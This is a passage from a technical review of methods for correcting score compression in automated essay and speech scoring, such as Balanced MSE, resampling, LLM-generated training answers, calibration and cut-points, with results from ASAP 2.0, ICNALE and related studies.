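Balanced MSE, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2022, builds the frequency of each score into the model of the data instead of reweighting the errors. Write p_train(y) for the proportion of training essays with score y, and p_bal(y | x) for the probability that essay x deserves y in a population where all scores are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability in the skewed training set is

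p_train(y | x) = p_bal(y | x) × p_train(y) / ∫ p_bal(y′ | x) × p_train(y′) dy′

The scorer's prediction ŷ is the centre of a bell curve N(y; ŷ, σ²) that stands for p_bal, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Training then maximises the probability of the human scores under the formula above, which means minimising its negative logarithm. The term with p_train(y) alone does not depend on the model, so it drops out, leaving

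loss = −log N(y; ŷ, σ²) + log ∫ N(y′; ŷ, σ²) × p_train(y′) dy′

The first term is the ordinary squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The second term is higher when the prediction is close to common scores, so it discourages the model from defaulting to them. With the ASAP 2.0 proportions and a noise variance of 0.75, summing over the six levels makes this term −1.24 for a prediction of 3 and −3.63 for a prediction of 6. After training, the scorer outputs ŷ without any conversion.

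The integral has an exact solution if a mixture of bell curves describes the training scores. Another version uses the scores in each training batch as a sample of p_train, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the distribution. In this version, the loss is low when a prediction is closer to its own essay's score than to the other scores in the batch. The model can learn σ² during training.

Weighting and Balanced MSE both correct for the prior, but they aim at different targets. Weighted squared error still teaches the model an average, namely the average score of similar essays in a balanced population. Near the top of the scale, those similar essays include 5s and 4s but no 7s, so the average stays below 6. Balanced MSE estimates the centre of the bell curve, which can lie at the end of the scale or beyond it. In the worked example, that centre is the signal itself, and the results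 are:

| Training objective | Average for 1s | Average for 3s | Average for 6s | Mean squared error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.78 | 2.98 | 4.78 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 1.51 | 3.10 | 5.49 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Balanced MSE | 1.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Balanced MSE removes the compression completely, but it raises the mean squared error on ordinary essays by two thirds. QWK is the same as for ordinary training, so a developer who watched only QWK would miss that ordinary training underrates the best essays by 1.22 points, while Balanced MSE gets them right on average. Some of its predictions fall outside the scale, and cutting them off at 1 and 6 would lower the average prediction for the 6s to 5.65.

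Full correction may also go too far. A second human rater would average only about 5.2 on essays that one rater scored 6, so a scorer that averages 6 on them exaggerates the differences in quality between essays.

Ren and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with 1,024 training examples, then tested on evenly spread cases without noise. With the most skewed bell-shaped labels, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 5.52, and weighting by the true label frequencies reduced it to 1.40. With the least skewed, the errors were 1.94 and 0.09. Weighting removed most of the error but left more as the skew grew, and its results varied a lot with the random noise in the data. Balanced MSE stayed close to the true relation at every level of skew.

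This is harder with photographs. To estimate people's ages, Ren and colleagues trained a network normally and then retrained only its last layer. The table gives the average error in years, with each part of the age range weighted equally.

| Method | All ages | Common ages | Less common ages | Rare ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.92 | 7.32 | 15.93 | 32.78 |
| Last layer retrained with smoothed weights | 13.09 | 7.30 | 14.05 | 30.26 |
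| Last layer retrained with Balanced MSE | 12.66 | 7.65 | 12.68 | 28.14 |

Balanced MSE reduced the error on rare ages by 14% and raised it on common ages by 5%. Its estimates for rare ages were still off by 28 years on average, which makes them useless. Correcting the prior cannot make up for having only a handful of photographs of those ages to learn from.

Newer work on this kind of task addresses the scarcity of examples with rare values. Liu and colleagues' Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization finds the small change to the model's parameters that would most increase a frequency-weighted error, then updates the model using the ordinary loss with that change applied. This favours models whose accuracy on rare values doesn't drop sharply when the parameters shift slightly. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods at estimating age and distance from images. Age and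 distance are physical quantities, so these tests don't include the disagreement between raters that limits an essay scorer.

### Focal loss and BLV

For scorers that choose a level, the counterpart of Balanced MSE adds the logarithm of each level's training frequency to the model's outputs during training and omits it afterwards. The model then doesn't need to learn the frequencies itself. Researchers have tested two other losses on ICNALE.

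Focal loss comes from object detection. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct level, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × log p

where γ is often 2. An example the model already gets right with a probability of 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.2 has it multiplied by 0.64. Rare levels tend to be hard, so they tend to receive more attention, but the formula takes no account of frequency. A model that minimised focal loss perfectly would give less confident probabilities but rank the levels in the same order as before, so the common level would still win.

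The Balancing Logit Variation (BLV) loss, which Tsai and colleagues borrowed from image segmentation, adds random amounts to the outputs during training. For level k, with output z(k) and q(k) of the N training examples, the new output is

z(k) + α(k) × |δ|, where α(k) = log(N / q(k)) / (largest value of log(N / q(j)) over all levels j)

δ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The loss is then the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct level. ICNALE's usual training set has 299 recordings at A2, the lowest level, and 1,681 at upper B1, the most common. With σ = 6, BLV adds 4.8 on average to the output for A2 and 1.6 to the output for upper B1. Tsai and colleagues argue that this spreads the rare levels over a larger region of the model's internal space.

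However, BLV's formula seems to shift the prior in the wrong direction. The frequency correction described above lowers the rare level's output during training, by 2.6 for A2, so the model must learn a higher one to compensate. BLV raises the output during training, so the model can fit the data with a lower one. Without this bonus on new recordings, the model should choose A2 less often than before. If BLV helps, it is more likely because its random noise makes the model less prone to memorising its examples.

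### Are the ICNALE gains real?

Tsai and colleagues tested both losses on the BERT scorer described earlier. The percentages they report are consistent with a test set of 217 recordings, the size Lo and colleagues describe, so the table also gives the number of correct levels.

| | Correct | Accuracy | Macro accuracy | Macro error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 120 | 55.3% | 48.0% | 0.945 |
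| Focal loss | 119 | 54.8% | 48.1% | 0.965 |
| BLV, σ = 2 | 124 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 0.960 |
| BLV, σ = 6 | 122 | 56.2% | 49.3% | 0.928 |

BLV with σ = 6 got two more recordings right than the ordinary loss, and its macro accuracy was 1.3 points higher. The test set has only 17 recordings at A2, and macro accuracy gives that level a fifth of the weight, so one more correct A2 recording would add 1.2 points. Focal loss got one fewer right overall, and its macro error was slightly worse.

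These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. With 217 recordings, the standard error of an accuracy near 55% is 3.4 points. The two methods were tested on the same recordings, so a comparison between them is more precise than that, but Tsai and colleagues give one figure per method and no variation between runs. Other groups' results suggest the variation is large. Lo and colleagues report 57.6% accuracy and 55.5% macro accuracy for their BERT scorer with the ordinary loss, and quote 53.5% accuracy from an earlier study. The two macro accuracies for nominally the same scorer differ by 7.6 points, about six times BLV's gain.

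Better information about the speech made a much larger difference than any change of loss. In Lo and colleagues' tests, switching from transcripts to sound raised macro accuracy from 55.5% to 72.7%. Representing each level by three learned reference points and choosing the level with the closest ones raised it to 90.7%, and adding frequency weights to that scorer lowered it to 88.5%. The rise to 90.7% may be partly specific to ICNALE, where learners spoke on two topics and each speaker had a single level. If recordings of one person were in both the training and test sets, the scorer could gain by recognising the voice.

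### Score-balanced loss and ordinal outputs

Do, Kim and Lee (2023) designed a loss for pronunciation scoring in *Score-balanced Loss for Multi-aspect Pronunciation Assessment*. Most weighting methods look at how rare the human score is, while theirs looks at how rare the predicted score is. If the model predicts a score that n training examples have, it multiplies the squared error by

(1 − β) / (1 − β^n)

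with β = 0.9. The weight is 1 for a score with one example, 0.15 for a score with ten, and about 0.10 for any score with more than 50.

Do and colleagues intended this weighting to encourage rare predictions. But recordings that the model can't distinguish get the same prediction, and so the same weight, which means the best prediction for the group is still their average score. The loss can change how well the model fits different parts of the scale, but it does not remove shrinkage.

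The results on speechocean762 fit that account. Over five runs, the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.13 to 0.43 for completeness, meaning whether the speaker said all the words, and from 0.27 to 0.39 for word stress. These two aspects had the most skewed scores, and the correlations for the others barely changed. For word stress, the gain was more than twice the variation between runs. Yet the model's lowest completeness score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell only from 1.90 under the ordinary loss to 1.69, and the recording that received 1.69 had a human score of 0.

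An ordinal output layer uses the order of the levels. On a six-level scale, the model makes five yes/no predictions, such as whether the essay deserves more than a 1 or more than a 2, and the score is one plus the number of yeses. Liu and colleagues mention several methods of this kind in computer vision. Suppose an essay has a 40% chance of being a 4, a 25% chance of being a 5 and a 35% chance of being a 6. A classifier that picks the most probable level gives it a 4. The ordinal layer gives it a 5, because the essay has a 60% chance of deserving more than a 4 but only a 35% chance of deserving more than a 5.

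This avoids some large errors, but skew still pulls scores toward the middle. The ordinal layer outputs the median score of similar essays, which in the worked example is only 5 for an essay with a signal of 6. Keeping the order of scores is still useful when developers correct for skew. Yang and colleagues found that methods designed for unordered categories often did worse on ordered quantities than ordinary regression, because they ignore what neighbouring values have in common.

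### Copying rare work, or collecting more of it

The simplest change to the data is oversampling, which repeats the rare examples until they are as common as the others. Thirty-seven copies of an essay scored 6 add the same error to the total as one copy with a weight of 37, so oversampling has the same strengths and weaknesses as inverse-frequency weights. The repetition also makes it easier for the model to memorise the few rare essays. Undersampling avoids repetition by discarding common examples, but it loses most of the data. To match the ten 6s in the ASAP 2.0 sample, a developer could keep only 60 of the 1,000 essays.

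SMOTE, a method from 2002, makes new examples by mixing old ones. It takes the features of a rare example a and of a similar rare example b, and creates

a + r × (b − a)

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Every new point lies between two existing ones, so SMOTE cannot show the model a kind of excellence that no collected essay has. Tsai and colleagues make a related objection for speaking tests, where there are few examples at either end to mix. On the human-rated sentence pairs, a version that also mixes the scores raised the error on the rarest scores from 0.984 to 1.154.

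Of these methods, only collecting more real work at the rare levels adds information about what that work is like. In the worked example, a developer could run an existing scorer on unmarked essays and send only the 5% it scores highest to human raters. About 16% of those would be 6s, compared with 1% of all essays, so raters would mark about 600 essays instead of 10,000 to find a hundred 6s. This would miss about a fifth of the 6s, the ones the scorer underrates most, and those may be the most useful for training.

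Selecting essays in this way makes extreme essays less scarce in training but doesn't remove the pull toward common scores. Because the selection didn't use human scores, the proportions of 4s, 5s and 6s stay the same among essays that look alike to the scorer. To change those proportions as well, the developer has to balance by human score or use weights.

Even then, noise still compresses the scores, as it did for the Gemma scorer that Gayed trained on a nearly balanced set.

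### Answers written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to write the missing examples. Fang, Lee and Zhai (2023), in *Using GPT-4 to Augment Unbalanced Data for Automatic Scoring*, studied school pupils' short answers to four science tasks. Each scorer made a yes/no judgement, and its training set had five answers in the common category for every rare one. GPT-4 wrote four variations of each rare answer. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with different amounts of the new material and tested it on 60 or 100 real answers, half of them from the rare category. They repeated the procedure five times. The table shows the best F1 across the amounts tried.

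| Task | Recall on rare answers, nothing added | F1, nothing added | Best F1 with GPT-4 answers | Extra real answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.66 | Better |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.47 | Better |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | About the same |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.92 | Worse |

On the first two tasks, the scorer missed most of the rare answers before GPT-4 answers were added to its training, as expected with skewed data. The GPT-4 answers helped, but the same number of real answers helped more. On the other two tasks, the original scorer found nearly all the rare answers but also mislabeled many common ones as rare, the opposite of what a shortage of rare examples should cause. The gains there came from fewer false alarms, so they are not evidence that GPT-4 answers correct the effects of skew. Choosing how many GPT-4 answers to add after seeing the test results also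 overstates the gains. On task 1, F1 fell back from 0.66 to 0.58 when the researchers added all of them.

A larger study, closer to the essays discussed here, found almost no benefit. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, used seven questions from PERSUADE 2.0, the collection behind ASAP 2.0. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the rubric and five student essays at a given level, and asked for new essays at that level. This produced about 120 essays per level and question from GPT-4 and about 275 from GPT-4o. They then trained a separate scorer for each question, with and without the new essays, using between 20% and 100% of the student essays available for training. The average QWKs over the seven questions on real student essays were:

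| Student essays in training | Students only | With GPT-4 essays | With GPT-4o essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (182 to 289 per question) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 100% (912 to 1,447 per question) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Training on more student essays raised the average QWK by 0.05. Adding synthetic essays did not raise it, even when student essays were scarce and synthetic ones should help most. When all the student essays were used, adding GPT-4's essays improved scoring on five questions and worsened it on two, while adding GPT-4o's worsened it on six of the seven. On one question, about the Seagoing Cowboys programme, GPT-4o's essays lowered QWK from 0.77 to 0.61.

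Zhang and colleagues report overall metrics, not results at each score level. The new essays were spread almost evenly over the six levels, so the training sets held far more 1s and 6s than before. In the worked example, a change like that raises predictions for 6s by 0.7 points but QWK by only 0.02. The study may therefore have missed an improvement or a decline in how the best and worst student essays were scored.

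Other comparisons are more favourable. Liu et al. (not the group behind Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization) compared four ways of adding examples with less common scores, using two sets of responses. They tried plain resampling, "active" resampling that favours the most representative answers, replacing words with synonyms, and having a model such as ChatGPT write new responses. All four reduced the bias. Resampling did best overall, along with generated responses combined with active resampling. The benefit depended on how skewed the scores were, how representative the original answers were and how much variety the new ones added. Resampling adds no new text but performed comparably to generated responses, which suggests that much of the gain came from changing the proportions of scores.

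*Exploring Data Augmentation and Resampling Strategies for Transformer-Based Models* (Djagba, Haudek and colleagues, 2026) used 1,466 high school answers to a question about two electrically charged carts. Human raters had checked each answer for 11 ideas. Only 19 answers correctly combined energy and electric force, the most advanced idea. The researchers added answers generated by GPT-4 and by two methods that recombine words or phrases from real answers. With the phrase method, the scorer reached perfect precision and recall on the four rarest ideas.

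That result is hard to accept. Human raters agreed poorly with each other on the two rarest of the advanced ideas, and a scorer could match inconsistent marks perfectly only by luck or by having seen them. If the researchers held back a fifth of the answers for testing, the test set would have had about four real examples of the rarest idea. Perfect scores could also arise if variations of the same student's answer were in both the training and test sets. A convincing test would set aside real answers first, generate variations only from the rest, and report how many real examples of each idea remain.

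### When the model invents the wrong kind of weak or brilliant work

A synthetic essay is useful only if it deserves the score it comes with. Zhang and colleagues checked this indirectly by having scorers trained only on student essays mark the synthetic ones. Over all questions and training sizes, the QWK between the intended level and the scorer's mark ranged from 0.19 to 0.70 for GPT-4's essays and from 0.50 to 0.87 for GPT-4o's. For scorers that had also trained on synthetic essays, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

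The synthetic levels are therefore consistent with one another but differ from the students' levels. A scorer could learn to recognise how GPT-4 writes when asked for a 6 without learning much about how a strong 15-year-old writes. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts mark some of the synthetic essays to find out whether the intended levels or the scorers were wrong.

For synthetic essays meant to score 1, Zhang and colleagues asked for random typing errors, limited vocabulary, major flaws in sentence structure and no critical thinking. Real weak essays can fail in other ways. The scorer trained on student essays gave a 3 to an essay about driverless cars that a human had scored 1, apparently because words from the question, such as "driverless" and "car", raised the score. Misspelled synthetic essays may not teach a scorer that an essay can use the right words and still make no argument.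 Overall, the synthetic essays were also somewhat shorter than the students' and used longer words.

In *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, Bexte and Zesch (2025) looked more closely at invented answers, using 84 school science questions with about 43 student answers each. DeepSeek-v2, an open-weight language model, wrote 100 answers to each question for each of five labels, from "correct" to "irrelevant", without seeing any student answers. Its answers were twice as long as the students' and had a much richer vocabulary. When asked for contradictory answers, the model sometimes described what a confused student might say instead of writing as one. It also occasionally refused or replied in Chinese.

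Three types of scorer trained on synthetic answers reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.25 to 0.28 on real answers, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 when trained on student answers. Always choosing the most common label scored 0.21. Adding more synthetic answers, up to 500 per question, did not help. Bexte and Zesch found that the main cause of the low scores was wrong labels, since the language model often wrote answers that did not fit the label it was given. Language models are trained to be accurate, which makes it harder for them to write convincingly wrong answers.

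Either a model or people can check the quality of synthetic examples. *GRADE* (2026) describes a 2025 competition to judge the replies of AI tutors, where nearly 78% of the labels for spotting mistakes fell in one category. Teams tried oversampling, weighted losses and synthetic examples, and one team reported that some of its synthetic examples had wrong labels. *GRADE* has the model that writes the examples also check them before training. This can catch obvious failures, but a model that misjudges what counts as a weak answer may approve its own mistakes.

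Bexte and Zesch had people relabel the synthetic answers to three of the questions. Scorers trained on the relabeled answers then became competitive with those trained on student answers. One scorer, which compares each new answer with stored examples, did better with the synthetic answers than with student answers, but it needed more of them. Using a language model saved the work of collecting answers, but people still had to mark them.

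## Can scores be corrected after training, and what does it cost?

A developer can use a few dozen to a few hundred human-scored essays to move a trained scorer's marks back toward the extremes without retraining the scorer. This correction usually makes scores for ordinary essays less accurate, and it can't improve how the scorer ranks essays unless it adds new information about them.

The simplest correction adds a constant to every score. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating it from a small rated set. On ASAP 2.0, 10 rated essays were enough in their median case to show that a model was too harsh or too lenient on average. But adding a constant doesn't reduce compression, so correcting mid-range bias also means changing the distances between scores.

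### Stretching scores to the human mean and spread

ETS has used an essay scorer called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version whose scores have the same mean and standard deviation as those of one human rater on the training essays. The formula is

new score = human mean + (human standard deviation / model standard deviation) × (raw score − model mean)

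The conditional-mean scorer from the worked example has a spread ratio of 0.77, so the correction multiplies each score's distance from the mean by 1.29. Essays that deserve a 6 then average 5.31 instead of 4.78, and essays that deserve a 1 average 1.44 instead of 1.78. The mean squared error rises from 0.45 to 0.51, and QWK rises from 0.75 to 0.77.

Attali and Burstein matched the spread of e-rater's scores to that of human scores, although they knew that narrower scores generally agree better with human ones. They did so because e-rater worked as a second rater alongside a person, and they thought its scores should vary as much as the person's. They suggest that another scale may be more appropriate when e-rater is the only rater.

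After spread matching, the calibration slope equals the correlation between model and human scores. For a second human rater, the slope is the correlation between the two raters. A model that agrees with the first rater as well as the second does will therefore give the best essays the same scores, on average, as the second rater would. A model that agrees less well will still score them closer to the middle than the second rater would. With a correlation of 0.53, essays that humans scored 6 would still get an average model score of about 4.56.

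RSMTool, the ETS toolkit, offers this step as a standard option. It computes the model's mean and standard deviation from predictions for the training essays, which is risky with flexible models. The XGBoost model that Lee and Chen tested compressed its predictions heavily for new essays but hardly at all for training essays, so the formula would barely stretch the new predictions. Computing the mean and standard deviation from predictions for essays outside the training set avoids the problem. After stretching, RSMTool trims scores on a 1 to 6 scale to between about 0.5 and 6.5, and can then round them.

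### Matching percentiles

Percentile matching gives each essay the human score at the same rank. For 1,000 essays with the ASAP 2.0 score proportions, the ten with the highest model scores get a 6, the next 62 get a 5, and so on down to the lowest 79, which get a 1. Unlike stretching by a single factor, this can correct a scorer that compresses the top of the scale more than the bottom.

Percentile matching gives the corrected scores the same distribution as the human scores, so comparing the two distributions no longer shows whether the scores are accurate. After matching, a program that ranked essays at random would have a spread ratio of 1 but a calibration slope of 0. In the worked example, only about four of the ten essays with the highest signals deserve a 6.

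In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of correcting prompted models. They used 62,621 scores that four models gave to chatbot answers, summaries and similar texts, which people had rated from 1 to 5. The table shows median results on held-out data for three of the methods, with changes from the uncorrected scores in brackets. The distance column measures how far the model's score distribution is from the human one.

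| | Mean absolute error | Distance from human distribution | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile matching | 0.53 (−31%) | 0.26 (−28%) | 0.55 (+31%) |
| Straight-line regression | 0.55 (−28%) | 0.36 (−1%) | 0.56 (+35%) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 (−26%) | 0.40 (+9%) | 0.57 (+35%) |

Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the model's score rises, choosing the one with the smallest squared error. Both regressions predict an average human score for each model score, so they shrink scores toward the mean just as training does. Isotonic regression matched human raters' scores exactly slightly more often than percentile matching did, but the distribution of its scores was further from the human distribution than the distribution of the raw scores was. The median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494 after correction.

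In the same experiments, stopping after 200 rated examples left the error only 5% to 6% above the best result in each run. None of the methods worked on one collection, in which every item had its own rubric. A single mapping from model scores to human scores works only if the model makes similar errors on every item.

*Comparison of e-rater® Automated Essay Scoring Model Calibration Methods* (2012) matched the percentiles of ETS's e-rater scores to a human distribution, a bell curve and a uniform distribution, and found no overall improvement. The existing models may already have had the same mean and spread as human scores, as the 2006 version did, which would have left little compression to correct.

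### Learning cut-points

Cut-points divide the model's output into human score levels, so a six-level scale needs five. Rangel and Davalos set their starting cut-points by percentile matching on the rated essays, then moved them one at a time to raise QWK.

In one run with 100 rated essays, the cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03, whereas ordinary rounding would put them at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. An output of 5.03 was therefore enough for a 6, and any output below 1.83 became a 1. Moving the outer cut-points inward undoes some of the compression.

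The outermost cut-points are estimated from the fewest essays. A random set of 100 essays from the ASAP 2.0 sample contains one essay scored 6 on average, and about a third of such sets contain none. Using model scores to choose which essays humans rate would provide more evidence at the top of the scale than random selection, but the developer would then have to weight the essays to recover the ordinary proportions.

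### Dividing probabilities by training frequencies

The rule behind Balanced MSE also works on a trained classifier. The developer divides each level's predicted probability by that level's training frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This requires no additional rated essays.

In the worked example, an essay with a signal of 6 has a 17% chance of being a 6 and a 55% chance of being a 5. After division by the ASAP 2.0 frequencies, the 6 has about 63% and the 5 about 33%, so the scorer chooses the 6. A developer can also divide by the square roots of the frequencies, which makes a milder correction. For 1,000 essays in the original proportions, ten of which deserve a 6, the results are:

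| Divide by | Exact agreement | Recall on 1s | Recall on 6s | Essays given a 6 | Of these, deserve a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 32% | 16% | 3 | 2 |
| Square root of frequency | 53% | 52% | 42% | 11 | 4 |
| Frequency | 46% | 72% | 72% | 34 | 7 |

Full division finds most of the top essays, but about four out of five essays it scores 6 deserve a lower score. Dividing by the square root instead lowers exact agreement by about two points and gives about the right number of 6s.

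These figures assume that the model's probabilities are right, and division magnifies any errors at rare levels. An essay with a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 3% chance of being a 6 comes out as a 6 after full division, because 3s are 37 times as common. A model that gives rare levels slightly too much probability would therefore produce many false 6s. The method also doesn't apply directly to prompted models, since nobody knows which frequencies, if any, their probabilities reflect.

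### The price of a steeper slope

The cost of stretching depends on how well the model's scores correlate with the human ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the means are equal and the human scores have a variance of 1, so that one point is one standard deviation. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of s, the calibration slope is 0.8s, the mean squared error is 1 + s² − 1.6s, and QWK is 1.6s / (1 + s²). A model that minimises squared error has an s of 0.8. Stretching its scores gives:

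| | Unadjusted | Spread matched | Stretched until the slope is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio (s) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Calibration slope | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared error | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| QWK | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average model score for work that humans place 2 points above the mean | +1.28 | +1.60 | +2.00 |
| Average human score for work that the model places 2 points above the mean | +2.00 | +1.60 | +1.28 |

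Rescaling the model's scores to match the spread of the human ratings raises the squared error by 11%, and stretching them until the slope of model scores on human ratings is 1 raises it by 56%. QWK is the same for the unadjusted scores, which understate differences between essays, and the fully stretched scores, which exaggerate them.

The last two rows quantify the earlier conflict between a student and a teacher. The fairest score for a given level of work differs from the most accurate score for a given person, because some high scores go to ordinary work that the model overrates. Only the fully stretched version gives an average of +2 to work that is 2 points above the mean, but only the unadjusted version is right on average for the students it scores +2.

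No stretch can satisfy both the student and the teacher, because the slope of model scores on human scores times the slope of human scores on model scores always equals the square of the correlation, here 0.64. Stretching the model's scores makes the first slope steeper and the second shallower, so only a higher correlation can improve both.

The spread-matched scorer has a slope of 0.80 against single human ratings, already slightly steeper than the second human rater's 0.745 in the ASAP 2.0 example.

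### The case for leaving the shrinkage in place

Some psychometricians would shrink the human score too. The argument starts from a formula by Truman Kelley, which estimates a person's true score as

reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × mean score

With the reliability of 0.745 assumed earlier for ASAP 2.0, a single human score of 6 gives an estimate of 5.22, the same as the average score a second rater gives to essays that the first rater scored 6.

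Haberman and Qian (2007), in *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate*, extended Kelley's formula to cases where other information about the work is available, such as automatically measured features of an essay. The best linear predictor is a weighted average of the human score and the score that the features predict. It has the smallest mean squared error of any linear combination of the scores and features.

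In the worked example, the conditional-mean scorer has a mean squared error of 0.163 against the true score, and a single human rating has an error variance of 0.287. If the two errors are independent, the human rating gets a weight of 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.287), or 0.36, and the model gets 0.64. The combined score has a mean squared error of 0.10, lower than either score alone. If a rater gives an essay a 6 and the model gives it a 4, the estimate is 4.7. If a second rater also gives it a 6, the estimate rises to 5.1, because with more human ratings it shrinks less toward the model's score.

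*Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (Yao, Haberman and Zhang, 2019) applies best linear predictors to three tests used in high-stakes decisions: the TOEFL iBT, the GRE and a writing test for future teachers. Adding machine-measured features to the human scores improved the prediction of true writing scores. *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction* (Haberman, 2020) discusses issues that ETS testing programmes should consider when using the method.

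A best linear predictor minimises the average error over all test takers, but it underrates the strongest writers and overrates the weakest. The student with the estimate of 4.7 can object that the programme lowered a rater's 6 because most essays with similar features are worse. If people mark some essays and a program marks the rest without adjusting its scores, strong writers also do better, on average, when a person marks their work.

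ETS researchers have addressed a related problem for demographic groups. In *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) warn that a best linear predictor can put some groups at a disadvantage compared with a more direct estimate of the true score. Features may relate to human scores differently in different groups, but a testing programme normally has to apply the same scoring rule to everyone. The researchers add a quadratic penalty to make the predictor behave more consistently across groups, and report that it worked on the three writing tests.

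This penalty protects groups defined by test takers' backgrounds rather than their writing ability. Protecting strong writers would need a separate constraint, and the table above shows the trade-off. Whether to match the human spread depends on how the score is used. Shrinkage is reasonable when a score feeds into a further estimate, such as a prediction of later grades. The case for matching the human spread is stronger when the score is a judgement on one piece of work and students compare their marks.

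### One hundred rated essays from ASAP 2.0

Rangel and Davalos tested cut-points on the 1,000 essays for which their prompted models had used too little of the scale. They drew random sets of 25 to 400 rated essays, learned the correction on each set, and tested it on the remaining essays. They repeated this 40 times for each set size and averaged the results.

They compared four inputs to the cut-points. Two were the score of the single best model and the average score of the three best, chosen by their QWK on the rated essays. The third was the logarithm of the essay's length in words, and the last combined the average score with this logarithm in a straight-line formula fitted to the human scores. With 100 rated essays, the results were:

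| | QWK | Essays scored 5 or 6 that got a 5 or 6 | Essays scored 1 that got a 1 | Errors of 2 or more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
| Three best models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Essay length with cut-points | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three best models and length with cut-points | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

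Applying cut-points to a single model's scores produced scores at the extremes of the scale, but tripled the rate of large errors and lowered QWK. Averaging three models reduced the damage. Only the two versions that used essay length did better than the uncorrected model on every measure. The version that combined length with the three models had a QWK close to the 0.745 between human raters. It reached 0.716 with 25 rated essays and 0.771 with 400, so most of the gain came from the first few dozen essays.

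The 71% is weak evidence about the very best essays, because most of the group were 5s and a 6 scored as a 5 counts as a success. At the bottom of the scale, the combined version still missed more than half of the 1s, and using cut-points without length found more 1s.

### Length is not quality

Length alone had a higher QWK than the three models' corrected scores. This result reflects the human scores as much as the models. Attali and Burstein noted in 2006 that a program that considers only length can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, but is clearly not valid. They designed e-rater's features to be relatively independent of length, for instance by counting errors per word.

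The fitted formula from the run with cut-points of 1.83 to 5.03 shows how much weight length can get:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to s, slightly more than the widest gap between neighbouring cut-points. An essay twice as long would therefore usually gain at least one level even if all three models gave it the same scores. If all three models raised their scores by a full point, s would rise by only 0.57, less than the narrowest gap. Students who learned this could raise their marks by padding their essays.

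Rangel and Davalos recommend reporting a length-only baseline to show how much of a scorer's agreement goes beyond what length explains, but they don't recommend using length for consequential decisions. The three models added 0.07 to the QWK of length, raising it from 0.688 to 0.758. They clearly contributed something, but the result doesn't show that correction can bring model judgements alone up to human agreement.

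### New essay questions

A teacher who sets a new question may have no rated essays for it, so Rangel and Davalos learned the correction on six of the seven ASAP 2.0 questions and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each question. The average QWK was 0.74 for models plus length, 0.67 for length alone, 0.62 for the three models with cut-points and 0.58 for the best uncorrected model. Models plus length reached 0.70 on five of the seven questions.

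The correction with a length term did worse than the uncorrected model on a question about car-free cities, with a QWK of 0.63 against 0.70. Length alone reached 0.49. Essays on this question were the longest, with a median of 436 words against about 340 in the whole sample, but their average human score was no higher, so a formula learned on the other questions would overrate them. The three models without length kept a QWK of 0.70 on this question, so the model scores transferred better than the length term.

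The transfer test also had more data than most teachers will have. The six questions used to learn each correction had at least 717 rated essays in total, rather than 100.

### Why whole-number scores limit the correction

Correction can do little for a prompted scorer that answers in whole numbers. In this experiment, a single model gave nearly all the essays a 2, 3 or 4, and a cut-point can only move all the essays with the same score together. Raising the strong essays in the "4" group to a 5 means raising every essay in that group, including those that people scored 3. This is why cut-points on one model produced so many large errors. The single model needed 400 rated essays before its corrected QWK, 0.601, exceeded the uncorrected 0.590.

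Averaging three models gives scores in steps of a third, which allows finer cut-points. Another option is to use the probabilities a model assigns to each score instead of its final answer. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, using the probabilities reduced the distance from the human distribution only from 0.26 to 0.24 and left the average error unchanged at 0.53.

Asking the model for more detailed judgements helped much more. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, turned the ASAP 2.0 rubric into a fixed checklist. The model marked each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cited evidence from the essay. A regression combined the results into a continuous score, which percentile matching converted to the human scale.

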